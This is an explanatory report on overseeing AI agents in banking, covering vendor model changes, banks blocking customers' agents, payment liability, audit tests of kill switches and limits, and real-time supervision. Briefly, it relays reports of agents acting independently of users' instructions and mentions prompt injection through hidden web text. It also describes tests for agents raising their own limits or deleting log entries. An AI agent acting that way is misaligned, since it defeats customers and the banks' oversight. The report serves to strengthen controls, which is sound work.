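| Access to logs | The bank can record everything it sends and receives | Some models return only a summary of their reasoning |
| Audit rights | Microsoft offered them to financial firms that use its cloud services | How a developer trained the model |
| Incident notice | Standard terms covered breaches of personal data | A fall in the quality of decisions |
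| Tested second supplier | The bank has to arrange this itself | Faults that both suppliers share |

Staying on one model version would have prevented the invented update, but the model's behaviour can still change. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that three faults in the systems running its models had made some of Claude's answers worse over the previous weeks. In the worst hour, one fault affected 16% of requests to one model. The model's version had not changed, so a bank that monitored only the version number would have missed the problem.

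Vendors have reasons to refuse to guarantee a model's availability for longer. Every old model they keep available takes up computing capacity, and a bank that stays on an old version keeps its weaknesses, including any that let fraudsters mislead the model. A bank that needs a model to stay the same can run one whose developer has published the weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The bank is then responsible for securing, running and updating the model.

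Large banks described similar gaps in a case study in the FSB draft. They often knew little about a vendor's training data, the details of its model or what the vendor did with their data. Some asked vendors for standard disclosures and, where the answers were incomplete, accepted indemnities, outside certification or their own tests instead. They also read vendors' release notes to catch new AI features that nobody at the bank had approved, which suggests that vendors did not always give them enough notice.

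An indemnity covers losses only up to its limit. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms in 2025 generally capped liability at what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. If the bank paid £240,000 a year, losses from ten days of the doubled error rate would reach that cap. A large bank may negotiate a better limit, but a small one will probably have to accept the standard terms.

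DORA gives European firms some bargaining power by requiring contracts that support critical or important functions to include rights of access, inspection and audit. A vendor that refuses these rights loses that business. American rules may soon change. The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) lists proposed guidance on third-party risk, dated 11 September. The OCC notes that the April model risk guidance covers vendors' products but not agents.

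A second supplier is useful only if the bank has tested it, because instructions written for one model may work badly on another. The bank could send 1,000 claims a day to both models and let only the first one act. If the first gets 2% of yes-or-no decisions wrong and the second 3%, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on about 49 claims a day. After the update they would disagree on about 68, so running the spare model would also give the bank an early warning that something had changed.

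### When many banks rent the same model

A second supplier helps less if every bank needs it at once. The FSB named reliance on a few service providers as a key vulnerability in 2024 and returned to it a year later, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025). If ten banks the size of the one using the dispute agent relied on the same model, one bad update would cause 4,000 extra wrong decisions a day. All ten would look for spare staff and another model in the same week, and the second supplier might not have enough computing capacity to serve them.

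Something similar happened with ordinary software in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines at banks, airlines and hospitals.

Each bank may have good reasons to choose the most popular vendor. A large vendor can spend more on security, and its thousands of customers will report faults quickly. The danger comes from many banks choosing the same vendor, so no bank can remove it alone. In its draft, the FSB asks firms to record which AI providers and supply chains they depend on, and to seek assurance about how those providers would cope with disruptions such as a severe shortage of hardware or energy. It also suggests joint exercises for banks and vendors.

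Regulators can see the wider pattern, but their oversight covers some vendors and not others. In November 2025, EU authorities published their first list of critical technology providers for direct oversight. The 19 providers included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Agents that customers bring

A bank at least chooses its vendor. It may know nothing about an agent that a customer has asked to pay her bills.

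The easiest way for a customer to set up her own agent is to give it her password, and then the bank can't easily tell the two apart. It can look for signs such as unusually fast typing or a connection from a data centre, but people produce some of those signs too. Suppose a bank has five million logins a day and agents make 1% of them. A detector that caught 90% of the agent logins and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the human ones would block 45,000 agent logins and nearly 25,000 human ones a day. Customers who use screen readers or other assistive software might be blocked more often than most, because their software also operates the page for them.

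A better method is for the customer to log in at the bank herself and have the bank give the agent its own credentials, which she can cancel. The bank then knows which agent is acting and can limit it to, say, $200 a month and three named payees. Open banking, in which customers let other companies use their account data or start payments, already works roughly this way. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, adds a digitally signed record of what the customer told the agent to buy.

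Major American banks decided in autumn 2026 to restrict AI agents' access to customer accounts rather than wait for such methods to spread. The first three sets of restrictions below come from Albu (2026), *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, and the other two come from Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026).

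| Firm | Restriction | Reason or evidence it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Citi | Outside agents may not log in or make transactions; some open banking providers keep read-only access | To protect accounts and information |
| Bank of America | Limits on agents' access to consumer deposits | Nobody has settled who is liable; a person should approve money leaving an account |
| JPMorgan Chase | No outside agents until its own protective tools are ready | "Rogue agents" that could number in the thousands |
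| Morgan Stanley | Outside agents blocked from its platforms | It had seen no rogue agents, according to a person familiar with the matter |
| Charles Schwab | Unauthorised agents blocked | It wants control over authentication and the customer's experience |

There is still little evidence of actual harm. Dunya News relays an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that some agents had tried to take actions apparently independent of their users' instructions. But Schwab's chief executive said that his firm did not have to block many.

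The banks also have a financial motive. According to Albu, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo warned that AI assistants could move households' idle cash into accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%, while the average American checking account pays 0.1%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost about $47 billion a year, close to half of the three banks' combined earnings. The economist also argued that losing these deposits could affect the lending they fund.

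For a customer with $10,000 in her account, the same shift would raise her interest from about $10 a year to perhaps $400. Developers can argue that she is already allowed to move that money herself and is only choosing a tool to do it. Perplexity, an AI company, made this argument when Amazon sued it in November 2025 over an agent that shopped in customers' accounts, saying that a user's agent should have the user's permissions. In March 2026 a federal judge in California issued a preliminary order against Perplexity, finding that Amazon was likely to show that the agent had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court soon paused the order.

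Either safety or self-interest could explain why banks block agents' transactions, so we can't tell from the present restrictions which matters more to them. Bank of America's own condition suggests a test in which an agent prepares a transfer to an account elsewhere with a higher interest rate, and the customer approves it in the bank's app. If banks still refused such transfers once agents could identify themselves, it would be hard to believe that safety was the main reason.

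### Who bears a mistaken payment?

Suppose a woman gives an AI assistant her bank password and asks it to pay a plumber $400, and it pays him $4,000. American rules limit her liability for unauthorised transfers, but this one may not count as unauthorised. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, which covers electronic payments, a customer who gives someone the means to use her account is fully liable for transfers that exceed the authority she gave, until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Dunya News similarly reports that a transaction can't be deemed unauthorised if the customer shared her credentials.

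The commentary refers to relatives and colleagues, and it isn't clear that software counts as such a person. A fraudster might also have tricked the assistant with text hidden on a web page, which looks more like theft. If she sues, the bank has to prove that the transfer was authorised. The bank therefore has good reason to worry about liability, even though the existing rule appears to favour it. According to Albu, regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions, and officials think the law may need clarifying on authority and liability.

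The OCC's non-binding framework treats outside agents as a matter of operational resilience, according to Morrison Foerster's summary. A bank may plan how to detect, contain and suspend them, and how to recover from failures. Such plans could help a bank stop a thousand faulty assistants, but they wouldn't determine who repays the $3,600.

British law offers a partial model for payments made through a customer's AI assistant. If a customer pays through a regulated payment initiation service and says she didn't authorise the payment, her bank must normally refund her and can then recover the money from the service if the service was at fault. The customer doesn't have to work out which company's software failed. An assistant's developer could agree to repay banks on the same terms, although this would help less if the customer had authorised the payment and the assistant had chosen the wrong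 plumber.

Responsibility becomes harder to trace when agents interact with each other. The MAS official at the GFTN event said clients were already asking financial firms for agents that their own agents could communicate with. Because errors build up along a chain of agents, the result could often be wrong even when each company's agent had performed as expected.

This could easily happen in the card dispute. The customer might ask her assistant what a £60 charge was, and the assistant, finding no answer, might file a claim that she doesn't recognise it. The dispute agent would then refund her and block her card, correctly following a claim she never meant to make. Before acting, the bank could message her phone to ask whether she wants to dispute the payment, giving her a chance to ask her son.

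## How can auditors and financial supervisors check that the controls work?

The bank now has many controls on its dispute agent, from a £100 refund limit to a rota of people who can stop it. The people who run the agent can't be the only ones who check that these controls work.

Banks usually divide the checking between three groups, which they call the three lines of defence.

| Line of defence | What it should do for the dispute agent | Sign of trouble |
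|---|---|---|
| The business: the head of card disputes and his team | Own the agent, keep its limits and instructions up to date, test the controls often and fix faults | Nobody on the team knows who could stop the agent tonight |
| Risk and compliance: staff outside the disputes department | Set standards, challenge the risk tier, choose test cases and block an unsafe launch | They have never delayed a change |
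| Internal audit: staff who report to the board's audit committee | Repeat some tests with their own cases and check the work of the other two groups | They reuse the disputes team's results |

The arrangement can create false confidence. In 2013 a British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that it had done so at many banks, because responsibilities had blurred and staff in risk, compliance and audit lacked the standing to challenge the business. All three groups may also rely on the same screen to monitor an AI agent. If that screen shows only the refunds in the agent's log, none of them will see a refund that bypassed the log. Auditors therefore need their own access to the payment system's records.

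### What examiners have traditionally looked at

A financial supervisor checks a bank from outside, mainly through examinations, which usually start with a letter and a list of documents to provide. CSBS, the umbrella body for American state financial regulators, has a cyber security examination programme for non-bank firms, with a notification letter, a document request list and procedures for examiners. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the list includes core policies, risk assessments, board papers and confirmation that the firm has installed software updates. When examiners look at a bank's models, they ask for policies, validation reports and the minutes of the committee that approved each model. They also interview staff and may review individual files, as loan examiners have done for decades.

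The documents are useful because nobody can tell whether an agent exceeded its limit unless the bank wrote the limit down. But a document records what its author believed or intended when writing it. Suppose an engineer raised the dispute agent's limit from £100 to £500 to clear a Christmas backlog and forgot to lower it again. The policy, the minutes and the validation report would all still give the old limit, and an examiner who compared them would find no discrepancy.

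Bankers doubt some of their own controls. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software to banks, asked 230 American banking professionals where their bank was least prepared for AI risk. Of these, 34% named kill-switch protocols and 38% named reporting AI failures to regulators. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (2026) adds these figures in its headline and presents the total as the share of banks without the controls. The answers support a weaker conclusion, because a bank may have a kill switch and still be less prepared there than in other areas.

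### Four tests of a working control

Auditors can find such gaps by making the bank demonstrate a control instead of describing it. The pass marks below are examples. A bank should write down its own before each test, so that it can't choose them to suit the result.

| Test | What the auditors do | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct an action | Pick one refund and ask for its full history | After a working day, the team still lacks the inputs, the version of the instructions, the tool calls or the permission, or fills a gap with the agent's own explanation |
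| Attempt a forbidden action | Request a £101 refund in a test copy of the system | The payment system pays it, or rejects it without recording the attempt |
| Trigger the stop | Order a stop without warning and time it | Nobody with authority responds within ten minutes, or a refund goes out more than a minute after that person gives the order |
| Seed wrong cases | Slip 100 wrong decisions into the reviewers' work | Reviewers catch clearly fewer than the 80% the bank relies on |

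Auditors should choose the refund to reconstruct from the payment system's list instead of the agent's log. Refusals move no money, so auditors should also choose some of those from the list of claims that customers filed. If the team can reconstruct all of 60 randomly chosen cases, the auditors can be about 95% confident that it could reconstruct at least 95% of all cases. The engineers who built the agent should not take part, since they may have left the bank when a real complaint needs investigating.

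To test the forbidden action, auditors should send the request straight to the payment system with the agent's credentials. If they ask the agent to pay £101 and it declines, they learn only that the model followed its instructions on that occasion. They can also request two £60 refunds on one claim, a refund to a different card, an increase in the agent's own limit and the deletion of a log entry. Ordinary code should reject these every time, so a single accepted request is a failure. However, the test copy may have different settings from the live system, and would lack the Christmas increase if nobody had copied it across. Auditors can check for this by requesting a £101 refund in the live system on a purchase they made themselves.

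When auditors time how long it takes to stop the agent, they should include the time people take to respond. If nobody with authority responds for ten minutes and the payment system takes another minute to start rejecting requests, the agent settles about 150 more disputes. Auditors will learn more from a test on a Sunday night, when people may be slower to respond, than from one on a Tuesday morning. Afterwards, they should check that refunds already in the queue stayed there, and that the old rule has stopped blocking cards with a "probable fraud" label.

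Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America technology executive, told American Banker that "a kill switch you haven't tested in production isn't a control". Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the FDIC, warned in the same article that taking an AI system offline in the middle of payments, with no fallback, is itself an incident. Keeping the test short limits that risk, because pausing refunds for five minutes delays only about 70 claims. Meghji also believes most institutions have not defined what abnormal behaviour looks like, so nobody would order a stop in time. Auditors can check whether anyone would by sending the alarms a false pattern, such as 25 consecutive refunds for one retailer, and seeing who responds.

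When auditors test reviewers by planting wrong cases, they should write their own, because reviewers may have learned to recognise the ones their manager uses. If reviewers catch only 70 of 100 planted cases, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because a team that normally catches 80% would do that badly in only about one test in a hundred. Auditors also have to count the right decisions that reviewers overturn. About one in ten of the cases the bank sends to its reviewers is wrong, so a team that catches 80% of the mistakes would cancel the benefit if it also overturned about 9% of the right decisions.

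The disputes team could run all four tests every month, and internal audit could repeat them once a year. An examiner could choose a refund on arrival, watch the payment system reject forbidden requests, and time how long it takes to stop the AI system, all within a day or two.

### What American examiners asked in 2026

American examiners have begun to ask about some of these controls. According to The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), a Reuters story from June, the OCC and the Federal Reserve now ask banks during routine examinations where they use AI in higher-risk work such as lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. Examiners also ask whether a bank can shut a system down, who has the authority to intervene, and how the bank makes sure that its vendors and their subcontractors meet its own standards. One source said that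 they ask about exit plans in case a vendor's system suffers a safety breach.

Reuters relied on three unnamed sources. The OCC did not respond to its questions, and the Federal Reserve declined to comment. Examinations are confidential, so better public evidence is unlikely. The sources described the examiners' questions as fact-finding and said no particular controls were required yet. A bank that has never used its kill switch can still truthfully say it has one, but it would find it harder to answer a request for the results of its last timed test.

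State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. In September their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use when inspecting AI, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. The material also covers generative AI, which the federal model risk guidance leaves out, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026).

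A wider change in American supervision may work against these efforts. The federal agencies have raised the threshold for formal findings because they think examiners focused too much on processes and minor issues, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Critics say the overhaul as a whole will weaken the financial system. If an examiner found that a bank took 20 minutes to stop an AI system in a test, the examiner might struggle to make the bank fix the delay, because it is only a process problem until the bank needs to stop the system in a real incident.

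### The case for watching in real time

Even a demanding examination tests an agent on only a few days a year. Tolomia (2026) reports in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* that JPMorgan Chase planned to introduce agents in 2026 that can work for hours without human intervention. Reed and colleagues argue that oversight must therefore become operational, meaning people should be able to observe a system's behaviour while it runs.

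They argue that before a launch, a regulator has to judge whether the firm has guarded against what the agent might do. After a failure, it has to understand the cause before it can judge the firm's remedy. Both are difficult when an agent's behaviour is hard to predict and reproduce. Regulators also look for patterns in breaches so that they can warn other firms, but one agent's breach may be a poor guide to whether it, or a similar agent, will do the same again.

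Reed and colleagues add that firms have a reason not to monitor their agents closely, because a firm that monitors very little can plausibly say it didn't know about breaches. Close monitoring gives a bank evidence of its own breaches, and what it finds for one regulator may show that it has broken another's rules too.

Reed and colleagues propose giving human overseers real-time access to logs, test results and system documentation, clear routes for reporting problems and possibly the power to suspend a system. They think this is feasible only with automated tools. Microsoft funded the research, but this seems unlikely to explain the conclusions, because Reed and colleagues also want regulation to extend to companies that supply AI.

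In the FCA's AI Live Testing programme, firms work with FCA staff while they introduce AI systems in live markets. An article on the OECD's AI policy site, *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?*, reports that the programme has run into the familiar problem that testing before launch cannot cover every path an agent might take. Firms often rely on human control instead, which the article considers a limited way to verify everything an agent might do.

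Reed and colleagues are most convincing about timing, because an annual examination can't protect customers from a fault that lasts a fortnight. They seem too pessimistic about learning from failures. With good records, the bank could trace the dispute agent's missing zeros to one line in its instructions, and other banks could learn from that. Real-time access wouldn't remove firms' incentive to avoid looking for problems unless regulators also decided what firms must measure.

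### The Mills Review

Mills (2026) proposes something similar in *The Mills Review*, which the FCA's board commissioned and which drew on 140 written submissions. He describes today's supervision as largely occasional and based on documents. Firms interpret their obligations, gather evidence and submit reports, and supervisors read them and ask further questions. One of his seven priority recommendations is that the FCA consider an "agentic supervisory model", in which its own AI agents would do much of this work.

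The FCA's agents would sort firms' submissions, test the evidence against the regulator's expectations, draft requests for information and track unresolved issues. They might eventually exchange information directly with firms' agents. People would still make the important decisions. Under Mills's scheme, an agent could prepare an action for a supervisor to approve, but the FCA would not let agents act while supervisors only observed. Like a bank's reviewers, supervisors would be tempted to approve work without checking it properly, so the FCA would have good reason to plant errors in its own agents' work to see whether supervisors catch them.

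Mills's best argument is about faults that no single firm can see. Suppose ten banks use the same model and each checks 200 random decisions a day. An update raises the error rate at all ten from 2% to 2.5%. In a week, each bank finds about 35 mistakes instead of 28. Chance alone would produce an increase that large about one week in nine. Together, the banks find about 350 mistakes instead of 280, which chance would almost never produce. A regulator that combined the figures could warn all ten within days, while each bank on its own might reasonably wait.

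Mills asks the FCA only to consider the model and leaves the decision to its board and executives. He also warns that closer monitoring could discourage reasonable risk-taking if the FCA reacted to every small deviation.

### Cost, confidentiality and skilled staff

Continuous supervision would cost firms money because, as Mills acknowledges, they would have to supply better and more structured data. He suggests starting with the biggest risks and giving small firms more time or simpler systems. The cost depends largely on what the regulator asks for. The dispute agent adds about 100,000 log entries a day, so a hundred similar banks would send ten million a day if the regulator asked for every entry. Twenty daily totals from each bank, such as refunds, refusals and successful appeals, would come to only 2,000 figures a day and be enough to reveal many shared faults.

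Ordinary examinations are a burden too. *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve and the OCC paused some cyber examinations of the largest banks in May. The regulators wanted to give the banks time to strengthen their defences against threats that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

Confidentiality is harder to protect when supervisors receive data constantly. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026) describes tighter security that the three federal bank regulators set out in July for highly sensitive examination material, such as reviewing it at the bank instead of copying it to their own systems. *Federal banking agencies coordinate handling of ‘highly sensitive’ exam materials* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, gives network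 diagrams and detailed security test results as examples of this material. A record of which forbidden requests the dispute agent's payment system had accepted would be just as useful to a thief. Examiners could inspect that record at the bank and receive only totals in real time.

Many supervisors also lack the staff to use such data. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues studied the problem for S&P Global and Digital Transformation Solutions between December 2025 and March 2026. They interviewed officials at six financial supervisors and one international institution, and used surveys of 148 supervisors and 174 private firms. Of the supervisors surveyed, 56% reported limited capacity to oversee technology-driven innovation, and 54% said they could not adequately assess AI tools and models.

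Supervisors also used generative AI much less than the firms they oversaw. Among supervisors, 2% described sustained use with continuous improvement, 16% had a limited deployment and 16% were running pilots, while 30% of financial institutions said they had fully deployed it. The gap is approximate because the two groups answered in different terms, and the supervisors' answers are about a year old. Digital Transformation Solutions owns a technology platform for governments, which gives it an interest in finding that supervisors need more technology.

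AI might ease the shortage of staff. One central bank told Fernández and colleagues that an internal agent had cut the time for a risk review from a week to less than a day, and had found issues that people might have missed. This is weak evidence because it is one bank's account of its own tool. Faster reviews are also useful only if they are accurate.

The OECD article, which has no survey of its own, reports that supervisors have limited data on how firms use AI and that many people find it hard to explain how a "human in the loop" should work in practice. Reed and colleagues suggest that only the major AI providers may have enough expertise to analyse risks across the whole system, and that regulators might require them to do so. But a provider would be reporting on faults that its own updates had caused, so a regulator would still need some experts to check the provider's work.

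### Who is responsible if the supervisor was watching?

A supervisor that watches in real time may share responsibility for what it sees. Suppose the bank sends its daily figures to the FCA, and they show successful appeals against the dispute agent's refusals rising for three weeks. If the FCA later fines the bank, the bank can reply that the regulator had the same figures and raised no objection. British law generally protects the FCA from claims for damages, so it probably wouldn't have to compensate customers. The greater danger is that the FCA's case against the bank would be weaker, and that managers would learn to wait for the regulator to call before acting.

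The power to suspend an agent would make this worse. If the FCA stopped the dispute agent by mistake, claims would pile up at 20,000 a day, and the bank could fairly argue that the delays were not its fault.

AI Live Testing offers a way to limit the problem. FCA staff review how a firm tests and monitors its system and point out gaps, but they don't test or approve the system themselves, and the firm remains responsible. The FCA could receive daily figures on the same terms, warn the bank in writing that silence is not approval, and let the bank decide whether to stop an agent except in an emergency. Demonstrations during an examination carry less of this risk, because the examiner sees how a control performed on a single day and the bank is clearly in charge the rest of the time.
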